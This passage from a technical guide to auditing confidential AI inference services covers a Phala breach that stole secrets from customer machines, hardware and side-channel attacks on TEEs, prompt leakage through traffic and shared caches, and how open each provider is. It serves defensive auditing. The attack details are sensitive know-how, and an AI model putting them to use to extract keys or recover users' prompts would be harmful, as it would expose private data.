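A few functions in Phala's management interface failed to check that whoever changed a CVM belonged to the workspace that owned it. Phala's developers had written this code with help from an AI coding assistant, and neither their tests nor their review caught the omission. The attacker needed only a CVM's identifier to change it, and collected identifiers from a public listing and from sources such as published attestation data.

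The first confirmed change to a customer's CVM came at 22:26 UTC on 31 May. The attacker later ran two automated rounds against 170 and 165 identifiers, deliberately sending only three to five requests a minute. When the attacker saved a new script to a CVM, the CVM restarted, and the script copied secrets to the attacker's server in the background while the machine started up as usual. At 14:47 the next day, more than 16 hours after the first change, a customer reported something odd. Phala fixed the bug at 15:47 and had stopped every affected CVM by 15:53.

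Each altered machine should have reported a new configuration hash in its attestation because, according to Phala, the pre-launch script is part of the configuration whose hash dstack records in RTMR3. A client that compared this hash with an approved value would have refused to connect. Phala lists the attestation chain as unaffected and doesn't say whether the measurements changed. On RedPill's machines, by contrast, the operator could add a login key without changing any measurement.

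That refusal would have come too late to protect the stolen secrets, because the script read them before any client could ask for a report. The key service could have prevented the theft by withholding the keys from an unapproved configuration, but on the affected CVMs, which used Phala's ordinary key service, it evidently released them. For customers who keep their approved hashes on a blockchain, the key service does withhold keys from unapproved configurations. According to Phala's *addComposeHash*, the management interface also refuses a changed script until its new hash is on the chain. Phala reports that the attack hit none of these customers, because the bug couldn't reach the path they use.

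It's unclear whether anyone was comparing hashes. Phala doesn't say what the customer found odd, so a failed comparison may have prompted the report. But if many clients had been comparing hashes, the first report would probably have arrived sooner. Phala kept a complete record of changes to CVMs, but nobody monitored it in real time. The company plans to add alerts and to show customers the record for their own machines.

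After Phala restored the original scripts, a machine that restarted with one would have reported the approved hash again, even though the attacker might have had its keys. Phala therefore told customers to redeploy the affected CVMs and replace their secrets. An auditor who arrived a week later to look for signs of the attack would have needed Phala's own records or an attestation report that someone had saved while it was happening.

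### What to archive

An auditor who wants to be able to examine a past day should save the following for every release, and the machine's evidence more often than that:

- the attestation report, the nonce, the event log and the GPU evidence, which a machine can't produce again once it has shut down;
- the chip makers' certificates, revocation lists and patch information from that day, because newer versions may give a different verdict;
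- the source, the finished image, the containers and the packages that went into the build, each with its hash;
- the Sigstore entry with its signed statement, inclusion proof and signed root;
- the machine's web certificate and the proof that a log contains it;
- the blockchain contracts' addresses, their owners, and the transactions that approved each hash;
- the list of machines that a router had admitted, and the part of each answer that names the machine;
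- the client's version, pins and minimum patch levels.

The public logs may not keep these items. The new version of Sigstore's Rekor log has no search index and doesn't store the signed statements, and Sigstore tells users to keep statements and proofs with their files. Sigstore also plans to replace the log from time to time, freezing each old one and eventually turning it off.

Certificate logs disappear too. Let's Encrypt, which issues free web certificates, divides its logs by the certificates' expiry dates (*Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*). In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down all its older-style logs on 28 February 2026. In *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, Boneff (2026) announced that Google was removing its copies of old logs because the Internet Archive now had them.

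That archive depends partly on one engineer's persistence. On 26 May 2026, Roos announced in *DigiCert* (2026) that the certificate company DigiCert would turn off a group of old logs in nine days. Nobody had saved two of them, and Filippo Valsorda, who was archiving such logs, replied that downloading each would take a month and a half at one request a second. DigiCert postponed the shutdown of those two and allowed faster downloads, and Valsorda had both by 8 June.

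The auditor can hash the finished archive and have an independent timestamp service sign the hash, which shows that the archive existed when the hash was signed. Sigstore runs a public timestamp service.

*Is private inference real yet?* saves the results of its checks in a public repository every day at 13:17 UTC. A check on Phala's customers at that time on 1 June could have found altered machines 90 minutes before the customer's report. A provider that knows the schedule can change the software just after one check and restore it before the next, so it's better to check at random times.

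## Physical attacks and side channels that a valid attestation does not rule out

All the evidence about a CVM rests on a signature that the processor makes with its own key. The client verifies the signature using the report and the chip's certified public key, and none of these depends on where the signing took place. An attacker who has copied the private key out of the chip can therefore use an ordinary laptop to sign a report containing the approved measurement, the client's nonce and a hash of the attacker's own encryption key, and that report will pass every check.

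An attacker who can read a running CVM's memory does not need to forge a report. The approved image starts, the processor signs an accurate report, and the attacker takes the prompts or the private keys from memory.

### The published attacks

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted bytes. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier SGX for PCs. Intel made the change so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed that a cheap device between the processor and its memory could exploit deterministic encryption.

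The details of Battering RAM in the table below come from KU Leuven, whose researchers worked with the University of Birmingham, and from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The details of WireTap come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Chuang and colleagues describe TEE.fail, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory modules.

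| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Stated cost | What the researchers obtained | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected memory, and a backdoored SEV-SNP machine that attested as genuine | No effect reported |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, in under 45 minutes | No effect reported |
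| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host's kernel | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD CVM | Defeated, with evidence borrowed from another computer |
| BadFuse (2026) | SEV-SNP on AMD's EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | None given | The secret behind all of a chip's report-signing keys | No effect reported |

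TEE.fail matters most for current services because it works on the newest processors. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about fifteen. Either would be short enough for a technician alone with a server. The attack also requires control of the kernel, which a dishonest host already has.

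The Intel machine whose key was extracted was fully patched, and the forged quote verified as UpToDate even though it contained nonsense measurements. A client that compared the measurements with approved values would have rejected that quote, but a forger can just as easily include the approved values.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, a feature called ciphertext hiding prevents the host's software from seeing even the encrypted form of a CVM's memory. It doesn't protect the wires on the motherboard, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM. In a confidential inference service, the equivalent target would be the CVM's TLS or encryption key. They also extracted a key from one machine in the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's machines shared. Likewise, if an inference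 service's machines share a key, an attacker can get it by compromising only the least guarded machine.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that current firmware checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and that the attestation report shows whether the check finished. AMD added the check after BadRAM, a 2024 attack. A finished check does not rule out the Battering RAM attack, because its device behaves normally at start-up and begins to interfere later.

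BadFuse requires no physical access. An administrator who can rewrite a server's firmware, often through a remote management system, can use it to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives its VCEKs. Anyone with that secret can derive the VCEK for every patch level, so a forged report from Milan would pass even Meta's corrected patch-level check.

Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. A client can refuse Milan machines by removing Milan's root certificate, and an auditor who finds that certificate in a client should recommend removing it.

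A forged CPU report also undermines GPU evidence, even where the researchers didn't test this. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its GPU memory, while the later B100 does. That memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so it is much harder to tap than a removable module.

### The chip makers' replies

Intel said that attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM are outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of security flaws. It pointed to an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail only needs to observe memory traffic, so a mode that detects altered memory is unlikely to stop it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption, so existing processors will remain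 exposed for as long as they are in use.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise said that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations. It said BadFuse required no action because the attack depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This is unconvincing because that flaw is in code AMD can't change after manufacture, so an attacker can always return a Milan chip to vulnerable firmware.

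Excluding physical attacks is consistent with what both companies had published earlier. But as Asad and colleagues describe, it means the customer has to trust the company that houses the machine, which is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor and that the design treats as untrusted.

### Where the machines stand, and which chips count

An auditor should therefore ask the provider for the data centre's name and owner, and a list of who can open a server. The answer should cover maintenance staff, whom KU Leuven gives as an example of people with enough access to carry out the attack, and any smaller host from which the provider rents GPUs. KU Leuven says that the attack can leave no trace, so inspecting a machine afterwards may not show whether it was attacked. The data centre's country also matters, because a government may be able to order an operator to cooperate and forbid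 it to tell customers.

Large cloud companies guard their buildings well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of Ritual, which uses TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. These measures make it hard for an outsider to plant a device, and an insider would probably need accomplices. However, the client's software can't verify that the measures are in place.

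It can verify which chip signed the report. WhatsApp's client lacked this check until Trail of Bits reported the gap as finding TOB-WAPI-10. To check whether a service accepts only known chips, the auditor should:

1. Record the chip identity in the certificate on many connections over several days, and compare the results with the provider's published list.
2. Run the provider's image on a server of the auditor's own, with the same type of processor. The report will be genuine and the measurement correct, so a client that connects isn't enforcing a list.
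3. Find out who can add a chip to the list, and whether outsiders can see additions before clients accept them.

The second test requires an image that outsiders can obtain and a client that the auditor can redirect to the test server. If either is missing, the auditor can look for the comparison in the client's source code.

Accepting only listed chips excludes outsiders' hardware, but it does not protect against someone tampering with a listed machine. The provider's own staff are the most likely to have the opportunity to do this.

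### Evidence of location

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's GPU evidence, like a standard CPU report, doesn't show where the machine is. For example, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its cloud, start it on an Intel machine in a basement, and get a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

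A 2026 survey describes several ways to show who operates a machine. Microsoft's Azure adds a certificate chain that identifies a machine as Azure's. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, with which an operator signs the identity of each processor it controls. At the time of the survey, Intel hadn't released the tools for this, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

Data-centre execution assurance is evidence that a TEE is running inside a cloud company's guarded premises. One proposal links the CVM's report to the machine's TPM and is designed to work even if the hypervisor is malicious.

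Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several companies, keeps a register of machines. Only its first level was operating. At that level, people confirm that a particular host controls a particular machine. The second level would use the TPM link, and the third would use continuous monitoring. Outsiders couldn't yet search the register. Phala and NEAR support the project and also sell services that depend on such hosts, so an auditor should ask who inspected each machine and when.

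None of this evidence rules out that someone has opened the machine. The table separates what a client can verify cryptographically from what it must trust.

| Evidence | Technical proof | Trust in people |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of chips | The signing key belongs to a chip on the list | The provider keeps those chips somewhere safe |
| Azure's certificate chain | A key certified by Microsoft vouches for the machine | Microsoft issues these keys only to its own machines and guards them |
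| Intel's ownership endorsement | A named operator claimed this processor | The operator has the processor and guards it |
| Proof of Cloud, first level | The identity in the report matches one in the register | The witnesses saw the right machine, and nobody has moved or altered it since |
| Link to a TPM | The report and the TPM belong to the same machine | The TPM is genuine, and the cloud company controls access to the building |

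Relying on the right-hand column is reasonable if the operator is a large company with much to lose. An audit should still describe this as trust, because a provider may advertise the same arrangement as proof that nobody can read the prompts.

### Prompts recovered by the host's software

Some attacks leave both the hardware and the encryption intact. The host and the CVM share the processor's caches, which are small stores of recently used data. The host can also observe which parts of memory the CVM uses without reading their contents.

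In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used such observations to recover prompts from an unmodified CVM on Intel TDX. The leak comes from the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces a model works on. It looks up each piece in a table, and the pattern of lookups depends on the text. From a single observation of a prompt, the researchers reconstructed text that was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3's. Their test machines had one virtual processor and ran at a fixed speed. The signal might be less clear on a busy server.

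Hornetz and colleagues point out that the leak happens on the CPU before the model starts, so protecting the GPU doesn't prevent it. All three generations of Intel server processors they tested were vulnerable. In November 2025 they notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In its reply, also called *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent this type of attack by following Intel's guidance. In a notice of the same name (2026), AMD describes the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and gives developers similar advice. The specific methods work only on Intel's hardware, though other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's.

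The remedy is a tokenizer whose memory use looks the same whatever the text. Hornetz and colleagues built one for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 pieces and found the slowdown acceptable, and *OTRO* (2026) explores another design. An auditor can check the image's source for such a tokenizer. If the service runs an ordinary tokenizer on Intel hardware, the auditor should report that the host may be able to reconstruct prompts.

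Some operators openly accept this risk. After another timing attack on TDX in October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* concluded that the company's products weren't directly affected, because the company trusts its cloud hosts not to tamper with the hypervisor. A confidential inference service that relies on the same trust can no longer claim that its users needn't trust the host.

### Answer length, timing and shared caches

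An eavesdropper on the network needs no access to the host. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Common encryption methods hide the letters but keep the length:

size of encrypted piece = size of text + a constant

The observer can subtract the constant overhead to learn the length of each piece, and the gaps between pieces show how long the model took to produce each one. This is enough to distinguish a one-word refusal from a page of advice. The service can pad pieces to a fixed size, which adds traffic, or send several together, which makes the display less fluid. An auditor can test for this leak by recording the encrypted traffic for a few dozen questions on two subjects and checking whether the subjects can be told apart by sizes and times alone.

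Another customer can exploit a shared prompt cache. To save work, model servers keep the intermediate results for recent prompts, known as the KV cache, and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same words, which makes the answer start sooner. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes two earlier studies in which attackers used these timing differences to infer private prompts, in one study by detecting which guesses were already in the cache.

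An attacker who can guess a prompt one piece at a time needs far fewer guesses than one who must guess the whole prompt at once. If each of n pieces has V plausible values, the attacker needs at most n × V guesses instead of Vⁿ. For three pieces with 1,000 candidates each, that is 3,000 guesses instead of a billion. If the cache only reuses larger blocks, the attacker must guess a whole block at once.

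Attestation doesn't prevent one customer from learning about another's prompts through a shared cache, because the approved software itself shares the cache. The auditor should find the setting that controls sharing and confirm that each customer has a separate cache. The auditor can also test this with two accounts, by sending a long, unusual prompt from the first, repeating it from the second, and checking whether the second reply starts sooner than the reply to a new prompt of equal length. If the service reports how many input tokens came from the cache, that count shows whether the second account reused the first's entry, without any need to measure delays.

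A gateway that can't decrypt the prompt can still measure the same traffic as an eavesdropper, and it may also know which account the traffic belongs to. Padding protects against such a gateway only if the client pads the prompt and the CVM pads the answer before sending them. An auditor should therefore repeat the traffic test on the data the gateway receives, including the headers.

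## Which items can be checked from public information

Someone with a laptop and no special access can do many of the checks on the list, though how many depends on the product. Providers share some evidence only with customers or invited researchers, and do not share some of it at all. An auditor should sort the items by who can check them before starting, because an item that nobody outside the provider can check is not evidence for or against the service.

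### Who can see what

Anyone can usually read the expected hashes and version logs. Publishing a hash takes a provider almost no effort and reveals none of the code behind it, and public logs such as Sigstore's already exist.

It is harder to predict whether a company will publish its source code. A company that serves other people's open models has few secrets in its serving software and wins customers by being open to inspection, so it tends to publish the code. A company with its own models and serving software tends to publish only part of the code or none. The layers beneath the serving software have become more open. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists AMD's SEV firmware, Intel's TDX modules and Arm's firmware among the components that are now open source.

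Live reports and encryption keys go to anyone who can connect, because client software needs them before it sends a prompt. The requirements for connecting differ by service. NEAR AI's gateway gives its report to anyone, Phala's requires an API key, WhatsApp's sends it to the app, and each Cohere customer has a separate deployment. The same people can get GPU evidence if the provider passes it on. A signed receipt is useful only to the customer who sent the request, since nobody else has the text to hash.

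A second restricted group consists of invited researchers and auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement. They may see closed source code, the command that starts each virtual machine, and the names of the people who can approve a release. Providers withhold these partly for commercial reasons and partly because a list of people with access is useful to an attacker.

Other facts can't be checked from public information. They include the value an operator gave a setting that no measurement covers, what happened to billing records after they left the CVM, and who opened a server on a given day. An auditor can interview staff about them, but no hardware attestation backs the answers. Some items can be checked only in part. On RedPill's development image, anyone could see that the operator was allowed to supply a login key, but only the operator knew whether it had done so.

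A public statement that evidence exists is no substitute for the evidence. Chutes, which hosts some of RedPill's models, marks confidential models in its public catalogue with a true-or-false field, but it tells developers not to describe a response as a cryptographic attestation unless their software has validated the Intel quote. The same caution applies to every badge and catalogue entry mentioned below.

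### The products compared

The table shows the status of each item on 5 December 2026. "Users" means people need an account, a contract or the provider's own device or app to get the item. "Planned" means the provider has announced the item, but there is no sign yet that it is available. "Not published" means the provider or an outside source describes the item as closed or undisclosed. "Not found" means the available documentation neither supplies the item nor rules it out, so it may still exist.

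| Product | Source code | Expected hashes | Live report | Key certificate | GPU evidence | Version log | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Part public | Public | Users | Users | No separate GPU | Public | 2024 to 2026 |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Google Cloud | Host software described as open | Planned | Planned, for researchers | Not found | Not found | Planned | June 2026 |
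| WhatsApp Private Processing | Not published | Public | Users | Users | Not found | Public | Outside audit, 2025 to April 2026 |
| Google Private AI Compute | Not published | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found (it uses Google's own chips) | Not found | 2025 to June 2026 |
| Tinfoil | Public | Public | Public, for the router | Public | Checked inside the CVM, not passed on | Public | 2026 |
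| NEAR AI | Part public | Public, for configurations | Public | Public | Public | Public, for configurations | May to August 2026 |
| Phala and RedPill | Public | Not found for each gateway release | Users | Users | Users, for some models | Not published in May | May to November 2026 |
| Venice | Not found | Not found | Users, for some models | Users, for some models | Users, for some models | Not found | May to November 2026 |
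| Cohere Model Vault | Statements conflict | Public | Users | Users | Users | Public | September to November 2026 |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | November 2026 |

A service with many public items is easier to audit, but not necessarily safer. Outsiders could find the faults described earlier because Phala's code and settings are public, but nobody outside Google can look for similar faults in Private AI Compute.

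### Apple, WhatsApp and Google

Apple publishes the software that runs on its own machines mainly as binaries. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment that runs on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download each release, start it in a virtual machine, and modify or debug it. The application software runs as it does in production, but Apple has adapted the boot process and the kernel, so researchers can learn little about those two parts from tests in this environment.

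Apple's published source includes the code that builds and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the rule about logged releases, and the filter that decides which log entries may leave a machine. An auditor would want to read these three parts first. But Apple releases the code under a limited-use licence and publishes only part of the source, so nobody can rebuild a whole image from it.

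Live evidence goes to the user's device. According to a topic list recorded by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, Apple's security guide has one appendix on the contents of an attestation bundle and another on the transparency data that users can find on their own devices. Evidence about the hardware is harder to get. Apple says its staff take high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture and check the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an observer from outside the company monitoring the process, but outsiders can't repeat that inspection. An outside auditor has also reported on how Apple sets up the machines, but the report is meant only for specified groups of readers (Apple, 2026).

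Most of the evidence for the extension to Google's data centres is promised but not yet available. Apple wrote in June 2026 that it would publish all binaries, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live machines in a research mode through its bounty programme. It also promised an updated security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas's list of the guide's topics has no heading that mentions Google or NVIDIA. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple engineered an open-source host stack for the service, which would let outsiders inspect a layer that most cloud companies keep closed.

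Apple says it bases attestation on keys from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. If that works as described, an attacker with one stolen Intel key couldn't impersonate a machine. This feature is worth testing as soon as the evidence appears.

WhatsApp's users can see hashes of the software but not Meta's source code. A phone can confirm that it has connected to a machine running an image in the public log, and researchers can check the log for unexpected entries. Hess and colleagues' recommendations also refer to Meta publishing the images after logging them, so outsiders may be able to reverse-engineer the binaries. The public still depends on Trail of Bits' audit to know what the code does.

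Outsiders can check less about Google's Private AI Compute than about any other product already in general use. In a technical brief, Google says that an external auditor has validated the system's design against strict privacy and security guidelines, and links to a public report by the security company NCC Group. Google calls this a foundational step and lists further attestation and transparency on its roadmap. Validating the design doesn't show which software a machine is running today. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of the same kind, describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify because the implementation is closed and there is no binary to inspect. The open host software that Google built for Apple can't be used to check Private AI Compute, because it belongs to a different service.

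### Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Phala and Venice

Tinfoil comes closest to making the full set public. Its code is on GitHub, its expected measurements are in Sigstore's log, and its web certificates are in certificate transparency logs. Each certificate includes a hash of the attestation report. Tinfoil says this is partly because anyone can run the same image on their own hardware and get a valid report with the right measurement. The certificate ties the report to a tinfoil.sh domain, which a stranger doesn't control. The public records lack GPU evidence, so an outside auditor has to read the boot code instead. There is also no supported tool for searching old records.

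NEAR AI publishes changes to its approved configurations on the Base blockchain and makes its hardware evidence available to anyone. In August 2026, NEAR AI (2026) added signed tokens from Intel's attestation service, so customers no longer depend on NEAR AI to check its own quotes. These tokens confirm that a trust domain (Intel's name for a CVM) is genuine and up to date. However, a genuine trust domain can run any program, as the unset list on NEAR AI's own gateway showed, so customers also need to compare the configuration hash. NEAR AI doesn't mention this comparison in its announcement and goes too far in claiming that Intel's confirmation establishes confidentiality because an operator cannot read an intact environment.

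According to Phala, the client confirms that its gateway runs an accepted release "when the caller pins accepted compose hashes" (hashes of the container configuration). A caller who pins none gets the other checks but not this one. The gateway also passes requests to other hosts, including Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Chutes. Phala returns receipts in the same format for every host, but the evidence for the gateway's connection to the host comes from that host and varies between hosts.

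Phala advertises no root access from the host. Auditors have reason to test this claim on the machine in question, because RedPill's Phala-hosted models had an operator login path in May, and Bednar found a possible root key on Phala's gateway for Venice in August.

RedPill describes two layers of protection. In the first, a TEE handles the request and the response, but the model can belong to any provider, including ordinary ones. Only the second layer runs the model on a protected GPU. A valid report from RedPill's gateway therefore doesn't rule out that the prompt reached a company that offers no attestation in plain text, so the auditor has to find out which layer a given model uses.

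Venice relies on other providers for its hardware evidence, so what a user can check depends on the model. NEAR AI announced that Venice's users could choose verifiably private text and image models, and Phala hosts others.

### Cohere's code and OpenAI's closed test

Cohere's statements about its source code don't agree. Cohere writes in its documentation that the image, the container policy and the workload are open source and built reproducibly, so anyone can rebuild them. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), published on the day of the launch in September 2026, reported that Cohere plans to open the full serving stack to independent auditors. Cohere may have published the code after that report, or the two statements may cover different parts. Until an auditor has downloaded the source and rebuilt the image, the audit should treat the release of the serving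 code as planned.

Cohere publishes the expected measurements as signed policies in a public repository called Integritee, and the signature ties each release to an entry in Sigstore's Rekor log. Anyone can therefore see when the approved software changed, but not how it changed.

Kerner also couldn't establish whether Cohere's check happens once at start-up or on every request. According to the documentation, the customer's proxy checks the attestation for each session before exchanging any data, and each response carries an attestation certificate that the customer's software can examine.

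OpenAI's Private Inference is too new to audit from outside. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the test on 25 November 2026. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that only a few customers have access and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical design, the customers' names, a launch date or a price. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* describes the intended design as isolated hardware with verifiable access controls, similar to Apple's approach, but outsiders have nothing yet to check that description against.

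OpenAI has published more about a related product, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, and no customer content. A footnote makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. This doesn't show how Private Inference works, but it gives a future auditor reason to ask whether the safety filter runs inside the protected hardware and whether the exception applies there too.

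### Miller's daily dashboard

Andrew Miller's registry *Is private inference real yet?*, the source of many of the findings above, is the closest thing to an ongoing public audit of these services. In May 2026, its daily program covered 22 entries from four providers. By August, according to Bednar, it was probing roughly twenty providers.

For each model, the program tests up to seven things:

- whether the report contains the nonce;
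- whether the Intel quote is valid;
- whether the report data covers the key;
- whether the GPU passed;
- whether the key matches the service's stated signing address;
- whether the evidence includes the configuration hash;
- whether the machine behind the gateway is attested too.

Some tests don't apply to some designs. A model gets an overall green mark only if it passes every test that its design requires.

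Miller adds a grade of Stage 0 or Stage 1 by hand. The grade covers who can approve an update, whether outsiders can see updates, and whether the software has a back door or a debugging path, none of which the program can judge. The automated results also leave out reproducible builds, containers named by hash, and the origin of the key service's root key. *ERC-TBA*, a draft standard for using TEEs with the Ethereum blockchain, has a scale from Stage 0 to Stage 3, but Miller doesn't state on the dashboard that the grades come from that scale.

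The grades of May 2026 and the automated results for the same services look like this:

| Service | Grade | Models with an overall green mark | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with the Hermes client | Stage 1 | 0 of 6 | Configuration changes are public, and the client refuses any that nobody has reviewed |
| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | 0 of 6, counting the router | An audit found that the inputs the operator controls don't affect the prompt's path |
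| RedPill, hosted by Phala | Stage 0 | 0 of 2 | The operator could log in |
| RedPill, hosted by Chutes | Stage 0 | 0 of 2 | The evidence lacked a GPU result and a configuration hash |
| Venice | Stage 0 to 1 for the machines, Stage 0 for its instructions to AI agents | 1 of 4 | The machines depend on the host, and the instructions teach no proper verification |

Two more RedPill models, relayed to NEAR AI, had no grade of their own and no green mark.

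The two halves of the dashboard seem to contradict each other, because neither of the Stage 1 services had a green model. NEAR AI had none because of the missing check on the machines behind the gateway, which the Hermes client makes itself. For Tinfoil, the daily program collected no usable evidence that day. Two of Tinfoil's addresses failed to connect, and the other four returned neither a result nor an error message. The Stage 1 grade came from a person reading the configuration.

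Venice's lower grade is for the files that tell AI agents how to use its service. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, these files gave the wrong name for the encryption protocol, pointed to a web address that didn't exist, and included none of the standard checks. An agent that followed them would have accepted any key it received on its first connection. Software that runs its own checks never loads these files, so the service could be reasonably safe with one client and unprotected with another.

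Bednar's August account contains no new grades, so the grades in the table are seven months old. Miller gave them before the breaches at Phala and NEAR AI. The account cites Miller's separate review of Venice as support for Bednar's conclusion that attestation covers only parts of the path.

### Reading a green row and a red one

A green row means only that one program, connecting at one moment, received evidence that passed its tests. It's possible that nobody has read the source code and that a user's own software doesn't run the same tests. The verifier also didn't check the signatures on some tokens, which made the green rows even weaker evidence.

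The only model rated green in May was one of Venice's encrypted models, hosted by NEAR AI. Its row still showed a failed test for the machine behind the gateway, but Venice's type of design evidently didn't have to pass that test. The model used the same encrypted mode in which KTibow found the unprotected answer key six months later. None of the seven tests checks how the service encrypts an answer, so this flaw would not have changed the green rating.

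A row without a green mark needs just as much care, because the label "gap" covers several different situations. A failed backend test is a reason to investigate, but if a provider withholds the GPU result, the auditor can't reach a verdict. Other gaps appeared because two of Venice's models took more than 60 seconds to answer and two of NEAR AI's were no longer offered under the names the program used. An auditor who counts all of these as failures will accuse some services of faults they don't have. The dashboard's code and daily results are public, so the auditor can look up the cause or run the test again.

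### Full openness or a named auditor

The main argument for publishing everything is that other people can repeat the audit. Public source code lets anyone examine each new release, including people the provider would never have hired. Four reviewers missed Venice's answer-key flaw before a fifth found it. If Venice had opened its format to only one invited firm, the search might have ended with the first report that found no flaws.

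Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold some items, but they tend to withhold more than those reasons justify. Secret weights are the clearest case. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the confidentiality of the user's data and that of the model as separate aspects of the problem, and a provider can also separate them when deciding what to publish. It can keep the weights encrypted, commit to them with a hash, and still release the code that handles the prompt. Serving code may reveal something about a model's structure, which is a fair reason to withhold certain files, but not the code that writes logs.

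Attackers can also read published code, and AI tools have helped both them and defenders find bugs faster. The danger is greater than for an ordinary service, because a confidential service that avoids detailed logs may be less likely to notice an intruder. But insiders, whom the design treats as possible attackers, can already read the source, and keeping it closed stops outside reviewers from looking for anything an insider may have planted.

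Apple lets outsiders attack the Private Cloud Compute software and pays them for successful attacks. Its bounties go up to $1,000,000 for remotely running arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, $250,000 for remotely accessing request data outside the protected area, and $100,000 for running code that the attestation doesn't cover. Malicious attackers can also study the published binaries, but Apple evidently considers that risk acceptable.

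If a provider publishes exactly how its safety filter detects misuse, people can practise evading it. The provider could keep the filter's weights secret but publish the code around it, so that outsiders can confirm that only a category and a severity leave the machine. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can improve both privacy and safety.

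Giving a named outside auditor access to everything is a middle course, and for some items it works better than openness. Public source code would not have revealed that a Meta engineer built firmware by hand. An auditor inside the company can see that, along with who approves releases and what the host passes to each machine. But the auditor sees only what the provider chooses to show. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates. The paper's list of threats includes such a company subverting attestation or lying about which model it runs. Confidential inference exists to protect users from that company, so an audit that depends on its cooperation can't be the only evidence.

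The best arrangement seems to be for the provider to publish the source code of everything that reads the prompt, publish hashes of whatever has to stay secret, and have a named auditor check the facts that only insiders can see. If a provider offers only an audit, the published report should name the firm, state what the firm examined and left out, list any unresolved findings, and give the measurement of the image the firm reviewed.

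## What past audits caught and what they missed

WhatsApp's Private Processing has had the most detailed public audit by a named auditor with full access. Trail of Bits audited the service before Meta launched it and found 28 issues, eight of which it rated high severity.

Six of the eight high-severity issues were a missing nonce, patch levels read from the wrong place, no list of authorised chips, unmeasured environment variables, unmeasured hardware tables, and an image that outsiders couldn't rebuild. In each case WhatsApp's client would have accepted a compromised machine as genuine, and an outsider who only watched the client connect would have seen a valid attestation. The consultants found these flaws because they read the code and tried to break the system.

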